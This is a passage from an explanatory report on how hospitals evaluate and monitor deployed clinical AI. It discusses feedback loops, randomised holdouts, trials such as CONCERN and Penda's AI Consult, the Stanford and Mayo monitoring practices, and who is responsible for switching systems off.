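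| The alert has drifted and staff ignore it | 30 | 30 | None |
| The alert has drifted and the treatment does harm | 20 | 30 | 10 more |

The hospital can see only the third column. Data on more patients would make the 30% more precise without showing which row is true.

Retraining on these records makes things worse. The new model learns that such patients have a 30% risk. If the alert goes off at 40%, it no longer goes off for them, staff no longer give them early treatment, and 60 deteriorate again. A developer could instead use records of who was treated to build a model that predicts each patient's risk without treatment. But that works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and a nurse's unrecorded worry may have influenced both.

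### Self-fulfilling predictions

The opposite happens when a prediction of a poor outcome leads to less treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

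With some invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Alive at six months, fast-growing | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

In the hypothetical cancer example, twenty more people die within six months, even as the model gets better at ranking patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, rose by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose outlook seems hopeless.

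Such a prediction can also stop a hospital from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO then improves, but nobody at the hospital finds out that it could now save these patients, because none of them receive it.

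Calibration does change in both of these examples. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to decide treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome the model predicts. Steady calibration therefore doesn't show that a model benefits patients. They go slightly too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, because a model that found the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help could spare them the side effects without affecting their survival.

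They also work out what a change in AUROC means in simple cases. If a hospital used to treat nobody early and now treats patients with high scores, a fall in AUROC suggests that patients benefited, and a rise suggests that they were harmed. This assumes that there are two kinds of patient, that their proportions haven't changed, and that all of them used to get the same treatment. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the method only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper test.

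### Measuring accuracy when treatment interferes

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, show how to recover a model's accuracy from data that treatment has distorted. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0). Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under option a, with 1 meaning readmission. For patients without a follow-up, the share of the model's warnings that are right is

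Pr(Y(0) = 1 | the model predicts readmission without follow-up)

For a patient who got an appointment, the outcome without one, Y(0), is never observed, so it must be estimated from other patients. One way is to randomise appointments with known probabilities, which can be higher for high-risk patients. The analyst then weights each patient by one divided by the probability that they would receive the care they got. For example, a high-risk patient who had a one-in-five chance of getting no appointment, and got none, counts as five patients.

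The other way is to estimate these probabilities from ordinary practice. This requires assuming that every kind of patient has some chance of each option, and that the recorded facts explain every relevant difference between the patients who got an appointment and those who didn't. The first assumption gets less plausible as the model improves, because clinicians who trust it will book an appointment for every high-risk patient. The second can't be checked from the data.

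Feng and colleagues compared six such procedures in simulations, along with a naive one that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive procedure was the quickest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the model's accuracy had already seemed to drop when clinicians began to use it, but in other cases it was among the slowest. Randomising treatment moved patients from the more common option to the less common one, so it sped up detection when the model had got worse for the less common option and slowed it down when the model had got worse for the more common one. Checking whether the model was overconfident for any group of patients was the most reliable method.

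All of this measures how accurate the score is. Feng and colleagues note that finding out whether using the score helps patients needs a different kind of randomisation. The hospital randomises whether clinicians see the score, rather than randomising the treatment as it would to test accuracy, and then compares what happens to the patients. Even an accurate alert won't help patients if everyone ignores it.

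### Randomised holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of patients cared for without the system. Because the choice is random, any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce comes from the system. The main assumption is that the system doesn't affect the held-out patients indirectly, for instance through a clinician who sees the system's score for one patient and then watches the next more closely. Researchers therefore often randomise whole wards or clinicians. This requires more patients, because those on the same ward or with the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

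*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the early warning system based on nurses' record-keeping. The trial randomised 74 wards in four hospitals, so that 37 displayed the score and 37 did not, for a year at each of the two health systems. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the score and 265 in 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

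Patients often moved between units with and without the score, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Some patients on units without the score had probably benefited from it earlier, which would make the score look less useful than it was. The way Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths might have made it look more useful. Their analysis stopped at a patient's first bad event, so someone who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and then died there would apparently not count as a death. Since the score increased such transfers, part of the fall in deaths may come from this rule. A count of all deaths in each group would show whether it does.

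Taking the trial's death rates at face value, 0.95% without the score and 0.55% with it, we can work out what it would take to check the benefit again. With n₀ patients held out and n₁ receiving the score, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires

(0.0095 × 0.9905)/n₀ + (0.0055 × 0.9945)/n₁ = (0.004/2.80)²

| | Half held out | A tenth held out |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the score | 7,300 | 4,900 |
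| Patients with the score | 7,300 | 44,200 |
| Time needed at the trial's pace | 3 months | 10 months |
| Extra deaths if the score still works as well | 29 | 20 |

A small holdout takes longer but puts fewer people at risk. If the benefit had shrunk by half, confirming that any was left would take about 33,000 patients in each group, more than these hospitals could supply in a year. All these figures depend on the hospitals being able to randomise individual patients, and a trial that randomised wards would need more patients.

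A holdout also supplies undistorted data for retraining. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose choosing its size by minimising the total cost to patients:

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost to a held-out patient, and k₂(n) is the average cost to everyone else when the model has learned from n patients. A very small holdout produces a poor model that then guides everyone else's care, while a very large one leaves many patients without guidance for little gain in accuracy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues demonstrate the method on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The best holdout size depends heavily on k₁, which someone has to estimate before the holdout exists.

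### A tool tested twice in Kenya

Benefit is harder to measure where few patients come to serious harm. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. A language model reads what the clinician enters during the visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Researchers have studied the tool's effects twice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. All but one of the study's authors worked for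 Penda, which runs the clinics, or for OpenAI, which makes the tool's language model.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised the 103 clinicians rather than patients, since clinicians who used the tool for some patients could hardly have forgotten what it taught them when treating others. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients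 with the tool and only 24 without.

As in the first study, reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI. But patients did not clearly benefit, perhaps partly because clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and not at all in 232. Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

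The two studies took place within months of each other and measured different things, so they can't show whether the benefit lasted. To find out, someone would have to repeat the randomised comparison a year or two later and measure the same outcome. A clinic that monitored only errors in its notes could keep reporting improvement even if its patients felt none.

### Stepped rollouts and switch-off periods

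In a stepped rollout, wards or hospitals start using the system in random order, a few at a time, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This suits an organisation that couldn't install the system everywhere at once, and every site eventually gets it. The analysis has to separate the system's effect from general changes over time, because more sites use the system in the later months. The design compares having the system with not having it only at launch. A hospital can repeat the design for a major update, but that compares the new version with the old one, so it would not reveal that both had stopped helping.

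Many hospitals instead switch a system on everywhere and compare the months before and after. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reported on a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score used to warn staff when patients are getting worse. Among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced it. But Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reported that the researchers believed staff training, greater awareness and automatic calls to emergency teams had probably also contributed. A stepped rollout could have ruled out a general fall in deaths as the explanation. To separate the effect of the score from that of the training, the researchers would have had to give some hospitals the training first.

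Scheduled switch-off periods suit a system that is already in use. Wards take turns working without it for a few weeks, in random order, so each ward serves as its own comparison. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* describes an earlier example of this design, a randomised crossover study on eight wards between 2007 and 2011.

The design assumes that one period doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful when people learn. Among the Penda clinicians who had AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during Korom and colleagues' study, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. Such clinicians would keep doing better when it was off, so the tool would look less useful than it is. Clinicians who had come to over-rely on it, as may have happened at the Polish colonoscopy centres,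 would do worse when it was off, so it would look more useful than it is. Longer periods help, especially if the analyst ignores the first days of each. Staff must also know when the system is off, or they may take the lack of a warning to mean that a patient is safe.

### Borderline cases and similar hospitals

A hospital that is unwilling to withhold alerts from its sickest patients can randomise only the uncertain cases. It picks a band of scores around the threshold, randomly turns the alert on or off for patients within that band, and keeps the usual rule for everyone else. This is the easiest design to defend, because nobody can say with confidence which patients in the band should trigger an alert. But the result applies only to those patients, so it would not show whether the alert helps patients with the highest scores, whom staff might have noticed anyway.

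Researchers can get a similar comparison without randomising if the hospital uses a fixed cut-off, because patients just above it should closely resemble those just below. The Hospitalist summarised such a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, with an alert at 65 out of 100. The alert reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency team, a transfer to intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), but it did not reduce deaths. The method assumes nothing else changes at 65. The score was updated every 15 minutes, so some patients just below the cut-off presumably crossed it later, which weakens the comparison.

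The choice of outcome also matters, because a drop in transfers to intensive care could mean either that fewer patients need it or that staff are missing those who do.

Comparing hospitals that have the system with similar hospitals that don't is cheaper and doesn't withhold the system from anyone. The better studies compare changes in both groups over the same period, as Neprash and Barnett did for Medicare's WISeR pilot. They assume both groups would have changed in the same way without the system, but a hospital that buys AI early may also be hiring more nurses, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for differences that nobody recorded.

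Comparisons between patients in the same hospital can be just as misleading. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study of sepsis alerts. Patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment, than those whose alerts staff took longer to confirm. Staff may well respond faster on better-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. The reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

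Randomising patients is becoming easier because ordinary record systems can carry out many of the steps. In *Development to implementation to evaluation*, Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) used Epic's standard tools to build a trial of a machine-learning sepsis tool into its record system. The software finds eligible patients, randomises them and displays the alert in six emergency departments and 17 intensive care units at Emory Healthcare. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes how NYU Langone Health randomises different versions of its alerts as part of routine care. After a first test of a flu vaccination reminder showed little change, further redesign cut alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day without reducing vaccine orders.

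Orders and alerts are easy to count because the record system logs them automatically. Connecting a model's outputs to later deaths or readmissions takes far more time and expertise. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, writes in *AI Monitoring* that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to do this comprehensively.

### How many devices have evidence from patients?

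*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 | 0.9% |
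| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as patient-centred only if its main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to carry on daily activities. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

The count of three is best read as a minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials mainly by extracting registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't read in full. A summary written when the device was cleared is unlikely to mention a trial that began later. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names combined with words such as "mortality", but this search could miss a paper that used a different product name. They did not search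 systematically for unregistered studies, and manufacturers may hold others they never published. None of the 34 listed trials is recorded as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so the list seems to have missed the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which used FDA-cleared software.

In another respect the count is generous, since the paper's own breakdown classifies four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. The researchers did not examine other medical devices, so the count can't show that AI devices do worse than others on this measure. The title's claim that only three were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is stronger than the search can support, but even if the true number of devices with outcome evidence were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of the total.

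Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. Software that measures an organ's volume on a scan may need only to measure it correctly, but accuracy is not enough for devices meant to change who gets treated and when. Even for those devices, the results of a good trial apply only to the version tested, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that this version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

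### Is it ethical to withhold the system?

When a system has lowered deaths in a trial, a holdout can look like refusing patients a treatment that works. In the calculation above, even the smaller holdout would lead to about 20 additional deaths if the score still worked as well as it did in the trial. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that patients' consent does not automatically excuse such harm. A holdout may be unjustifiable even with volunteers if going without the prediction could cause them to miss an intervention they need.

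But nobody knows whether the score still works as well, and the purpose of the holdout is to find out. If the patients, staff or software have changed, the held-out group might lose nothing or even be better off. Suppose the score now raised the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, as much as it once lowered it. Leaving it on for everyone at the four hospitals would then cause about 240 extra deaths a year, and accuracy data might never reveal this. *Ethical considerations* similarly argues that a score retrained without a holdout may underestimate the risk of the patients who most need help.

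Which side is right depends on how good the earlier evidence is and how much has changed since. If a recent, convincing trial tested the same software on similar patients, a hospital has little reason to withhold the system and would do better to test a new threshold or randomise only borderline cases. The objection is much weaker for a system that has never had a trial of patient outcomes, or has had several major updates since its trial, because its benefit is then an assumption.

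A hospital can also limit the harm. Held-out patients should receive all the care that everyone had before the system arrived, and clinicians should be free to act on their own concerns. An independent committee should review interim results and end the holdout early if one group is clearly doing worse. Consent is harder, because asking every patient on a ward is often impractical. The ethics boards for the CONCERN trial waived the consent requirement, but a hospital can still tell patients that it tests its software this way.

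Many patients already go without these systems because their hospital hasn't bought one or the software is down for the day. Nobody learns much from this because the patients who miss out aren't chosen at random. A randomised holdout of the same size would put patients at no greater risk, and the hospital would find out whether the system was still worth using.

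## What do hospitals check in practice?

Most routine checks in hospitals are simpler than a randomised holdout. Staff check whether the software ran and whether anyone used it, and less often whether its outputs were right. Stanford Health Care in California and the Mayo Clinic, based in Minnesota, have described their checks in some detail. Both have far more money and expertise than most hospitals, so their checks are closer to the best available than to typical practice.

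### Stanford's framework

Stanford's approach starts from what staff will do if a system goes wrong. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The plans cover system integrity (whether the software is running properly), performance (whether its outputs are right) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

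*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the framework by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that Stanford has such plans for 12 systems and lists who is responsible for each kind of check.

| | System integrity | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff measure | Uptime, errors, delays, broken data feeds | Accuracy, drift, results on test cases | Whether clinicians use the output and act on it, and what follows |
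| Who is responsible | Data engineers | Data scientists and clinical informaticians | Business analysts and the manager who owns the tool |
| Typical response | Repair the fault | Retrain or replace the model | Change how staff use the tool, or retire it |

Software logs errors as they happen, and staff review the other measures monthly, quarterly or yearly. According to OwnYourAI, Stanford considers retraining or retiring a model if its results fall outside an acceptance band of 75% to 125%. If these are percentages of the expected value, the band is very wide. Sensitivity could fall from 90% to about 68% before anyone had to act, and the model would then miss more than three times as many cases.

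Generative AI needs different checks. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, Stanford's system for running language models on a patient's whole record. ChatEHR includes automations, each of which applies a fixed prompt to many patients. For each automation, the team keeps test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns them whenever the underlying language model is due to be updated or withdrawn. The team also periodically extracts the same patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies, because an automation could keep passing its tests on old records while the live data feed was broken.

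Clinicians can also ask ChatEHR anything they like, so no set of test cases can cover every question. The team sorts the logged conversations by task and checks summaries, the most common request, against the record. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements the record doesn't support) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements the record contradicts). That is about two errors per summary, and users are told in a training video to verify outputs before relying on them. The count gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose, and it excludes omissions, such as an allergy missing from the summary.

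### One model from prediction to patient

Peripheral artery disease narrows the arteries of the legs and can lead to amputation, but doctors often miss it. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes a model that went live in May 2025. It uses diagnoses, procedures, lab results and prescriptions to pick out primary care patients who may have the disease without knowing it. These patients then answer questions about symptoms, online or at their next visit. If they have symptoms, their doctor gets a notification and can refer them to a clinic that compares the blood pressure in their legs with that in their arms.

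Under the framework, an integrity check on this model would verify that all four kinds of data were still arriving. A performance check would measure how many of the patients tested had the disease, though that leaves out everyone who wasn't tested. An impact check would count how many patients got through each step.

The impact review found a problem. According to OwnYourAI, some measures of these steps fell short of their thresholds, so Stanford changed the workflow, and a larger share of patients then got a work-up. OwnYourAI doesn't give the size of the improvement, but an example with invented numbers shows why changing the workflow can work better than changing the model. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients and 60% answer the questions. Of those who answer, 40% have symptoms. Doctors refer 70% of the patients with symptoms, and 70% of those referred turn up, which makes about 118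 tests. A better model wouldn't help the 400 patients who didn't answer, but raising the response rate to 90% would bring the total to about 176 tests with the same model.

To know whether the model helps patients, Stanford would have to find out whether fewer of them lose a limb or have a heart attack, since more testing doesn't by itself show that they benefit.

Another Stanford system looks for hospital patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care. It screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, which saves staff 18 to 20 hours a day, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. OwnYourAI reports that Stanford expanded the system's use after reviewing all three kinds of measures in a pilot. Clinicians respond to its suggestions by choosing options such as "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant". If too many choose "Not relevant", Stanford adjusts or retires the tool, according to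 *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide by Censinet, which sells risk-management software. These responses are a quick and easy way to check the tool's accuracy, but only for the patients it picked out. OwnYourAI says Stanford's monitoring has also led it to retire underperforming tools, but doesn't name any.

### Mayo Clinic's 17 radiology algorithms

Mayo's radiology department began using its own algorithms in 2019 but did not monitor them in earnest until spring 2024. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 of them, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs on scans, and the rest process images, for example by removing noise.

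Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and memory problems, and users file tickets when they see errors. Every week, dashboards and control charts show how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the patients or scanner settings have changed. Once a year, the team combines this information with users' opinions for a review that the department's AI committee requires.

| What staff noticed | Cause | What they did |
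|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that maps nerve tracts in the brain stopped running | A scan had a new name, so the images no longer reached the algorithm | Ran it on request, then updated the routing rules |
| An algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped running | A change to the IT systems | Withdrew it, because another model could do the same job |
| Radiologists seemed to be using a body-composition algorithm far more than usual | A new user was responding to results they didn't need | Explained the mistake and improved the training materials |
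| An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck crashed more and more often | New scanners produced very large, thinly sliced images | Stopped sending it those images and developed a new model |

None of these problems was a decline in accuracy. The first two algorithms stopped running, and a weekly count of runs was enough to reveal it. Before 2024, radiologists often discovered missing results themselves, which delayed their reports. A count works best for an algorithm that staff use regularly. The two that stopped normally ran about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs was a clear sign of a fault. Another of the 17 runs about three times a week, so by chance it would have no runs in roughly one week in 20.

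The team took longer to explain why the artery algorithm crashed. When it did, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch and typically had the images ready in 44 minutes, compared with 19 when it worked. Specialists reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. The team found the pattern only at the 2024 annual review, although the failure rate had been rising for much of that year. If the team had checked failures by scanner type every quarter, it might have found the pattern months earlier.

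Cook and colleagues do not report how many staff hours the monitoring takes, so another hospital can't use their experience to set a budget. The difference between 19 and 44 minutes is the time a failure adds, not the time spent looking for failures. Some of the checking relies on work that staff already do. For three algorithms, Mayo saves the outlines that specialists have corrected by hand and uses them as ground truth. Mayo also built all 17 algorithms, so its staff could change the routing rules and train a replacement model. A hospital that had bought the same software would have had to ask the vendor to make those changes.

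### What the national surveys count

In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65% of 2,425 American hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, the University of Minnesota reported.

Newer figures from the same annual survey appear much better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI by 2024 and that most of those reported checking it.

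| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Performance after going live | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Nong's figures nearly match the first column, so they seem to count hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Comparing Nong's 61% with the 82% in the last column would exaggerate the progress. On a like-for-like basis, the share rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, which is still substantial for one year. A similar confusion probably explains why *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that did any monitoring after going live in 2024.

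Hardly any hospitals said they did no monitoring, but 18% answered "don't know". The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, probably nobody is doing it systematically.

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals check their models. Only about half of hospitals responded, and a hospital could answer yes whether it monitored a dashboard daily or looked once at a vendor's report. The survey also covered only predictive models linked to the record system, not scribes or chatbots. Hospitals with high profit margins, those that belonged to a larger system and those that built their own models were more likely to run local checks, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy,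 bias* reported that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risk were more likely to evaluate them than those using models for outpatient follow-up. Billing was the fastest-growing use between 2023 and 2024, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI.

### Twelve studies with no reported oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a recent review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, seems much less encouraging. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

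None of the 12 studies reported a mechanism for ongoing review, but that doesn't show that hospitals lack one. A paper about a launch often covers only the launch, and its authors may leave out a committee that meets every quarter because they don't think of it as a result. Twelve studies are also few. Even if they were a random sample and had reported everything, up to about 22% of deployments could have such a mechanism and still produce zero in 12. Mayo's annual reviews and Stanford's feedback from clinicians show that some hospitals do have one.

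The finding shows that the 12 papers contain no guidance on how to organise clinician oversight, and that researchers don't yet treat such oversight as something they must report. The finding is also compatible with the survey, because an analyst can watch a dashboard for years without any clinician having a formal say. The obvious next step would be to ask the hospitals in the 12 studies who reviews the system now.

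### Cost, vendors and alarms without an owner

Monitoring is expensive, and it competes with patient care for money. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. In the same article, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Mayo's and Stanford's work suggests that Califf was too pessimistic about the richest centres, at least for systems they build themselves, though he may well be right about most of the others.

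In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the vendor of their record system. These hospitals may not know when a model changes, or have the data to work out why it is failing. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to require vendors to highlight any version change that could affect safety, and to prefer vendors that are open about known problems. A large health system can insist on this, but a rural hospital has little bargaining power.

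An alarm is useful only if someone has the job of responding to it. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work on these systems described mostly improvised checks. One clinical informatician recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so checking once a year had been a step forward. In Chang's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. But banks give each group a different job. If a hospital's four groups all have the same vague responsibility, each can assume that another is responding to the alarm.

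Joyce and colleagues recommend that every tool, even one supplied by a vendor, have two named owners, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who understands the software. Someone also has to reassign the role when an owner changes jobs, which is easy to forget.

Patients and families are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong with care, but they rarely know that AI was involved, so hospitals also lose one of their usual sources of warning. Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone ticks it, a clinician who specialises in AI and the tool's owners join the normal investigation. The flag adds almost no work for the person reporting, but they have to know or suspect that AI played a part.

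### When a hospital audits itself

A hospital that checks its own AI also has to consider its own finances. Stanford's finance team estimates how much each automation will save in costs and staff time and add in revenue. Shah and colleagues estimate ChatEHR's first-year savings at $6 million, and acknowledge that this excludes the value of better care. Shah Lab lists results for seven automations, mostly in time saved or cases processed. At least one of these gains probably helps patients, since a backlog of referrals fell from five days to two. Another automation helps the hospital recover underpaid bills. The list doesn't include patients' health outcomes for any of the seven.

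Stanford's impact checks also track whether flagged patients get the follow-up they need. But when two tools need the same engineers, the one with a dollar figure attached has an advantage over the one whose benefit nobody has measured.

A measure can also look good for both patients and the hospital when only the hospital has gained. Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, argues that current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI encourage uses that raise the total cost of care. A hospital that earns money from each test would gain from more referrals by an artery-disease model whether or not the patients turned out to be ill. A move to hospice may be what a dying patient wants, and it may also free a bed. Neither a count of transfers nor a clinician's click on "Reach out to team" can distinguish the patient's benefit from the hospital's. There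 is no evidence that either Stanford tool harms patients in this way, but Stanford's measures, as described, would not reveal such harm.

Joyce and colleagues want a governance team to oversee the people who run each tool, with no members in common if possible. That helps, but both teams still work for the same hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) describes executive sponsorship as critical for aligning AI with the organisation's strategy. Senior backing gets problems fixed, but the people who would have to withdraw a profitable tool may also be responsible for the budget. A hospital could reduce this conflict by pairing each financial measure with one that would get worse if patients were losing out. For the artery model, this could be the share of referred patients who turn out to be healthy. For the hospice screen,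 it could be the share of transferred patients whose records show they wanted to go.

### What a small hospital can do

In 2024, 59% of American hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI. A hospital of that size can't copy Stanford's checks, and it sees too few patients to detect a modest decline in accuracy within a year. It can still catch large, obvious failures, which are common, based on Mayo's evidence.

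A hospital first needs to list every AI tool it uses, including those that came inside other software, and give each one an owner. The owner can then check once a week how many outputs the tool produced, as Mayo does. The hospital can also add Duke's flag to its incident reports, and none of these steps requires a data scientist.

The next question is how often an alert is right. IHI describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that had an acceptable AUROC but was wrong most of the time when it flagged a patient. A nurse could have discovered this in an afternoon by checking which of last month's flagged patients had been readmitted. The right response depends on what the alert triggers. An alert that prompts a phone call may be accurate enough if one or two in ten flagged patients return to hospital, and the calls may have kept others at home.

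A doctor could check an AI scribe by comparing 20 of its notes a month with recordings of the visits, if patients agree to be recorded. After three months without a serious error, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of notes contain one. That could still mean many bad notes in a busy clinic, but it would rule out a very high error rate.

Small hospitals can get more from their data by pooling it. The American College of Radiology uses a registry to automatically collect results from certain AI tools, send each hospital its own figures, and look for trends across all of them. Where no registry exists, a hospital can ask the vendor for results from similar sites. IHI suggests every hospital should at least decide when it will review a tool, which figures it wants to see, and the threshold at which it will formally reconsider the tool. A small hospital that can't do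 even this for a high-risk system probably shouldn't use it.

### Who may switch a system off

Joyce and colleagues want every tool to have a plan for pausing or disabling it, including how staff will do the work in the meantime. Censinet adds that the tool's owner and the clinician responsible for its safety should both be able to turn it off immediately, without waiting for a committee. One useful test it quotes is whether anyone can say who could disable the system within five minutes. At many hospitals, the answer overnight may be the vendor's helpline, so the contract should specify how the hospital can stop the software itself.

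Restarting a model should be harder than stopping it. Censinet recommends three conditions: evidence that staff have fixed the cause, a successful period of running silently, and approval from the clinical owner. Permanent withdrawal is better left to the governance committee, because it affects budgets and other departments. Mayo's decision to withdraw its prostate algorithm was easy because another model was already available and the first had stopped running.

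Switching off a system like the CONCERN early warning score can put patients at risk, because it may be saving lives. An owner who sees an odd week of results from such a system should usually start by checking the data feed and warning staff, and should turn it off only if the alerts are misleading staff. An AI scribe that has begun recording allergies that patients don't have is easier to switch off, because doctors can go back to typing their own notes the same day.

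## Who checks when the AI acts without a clinician's approval?

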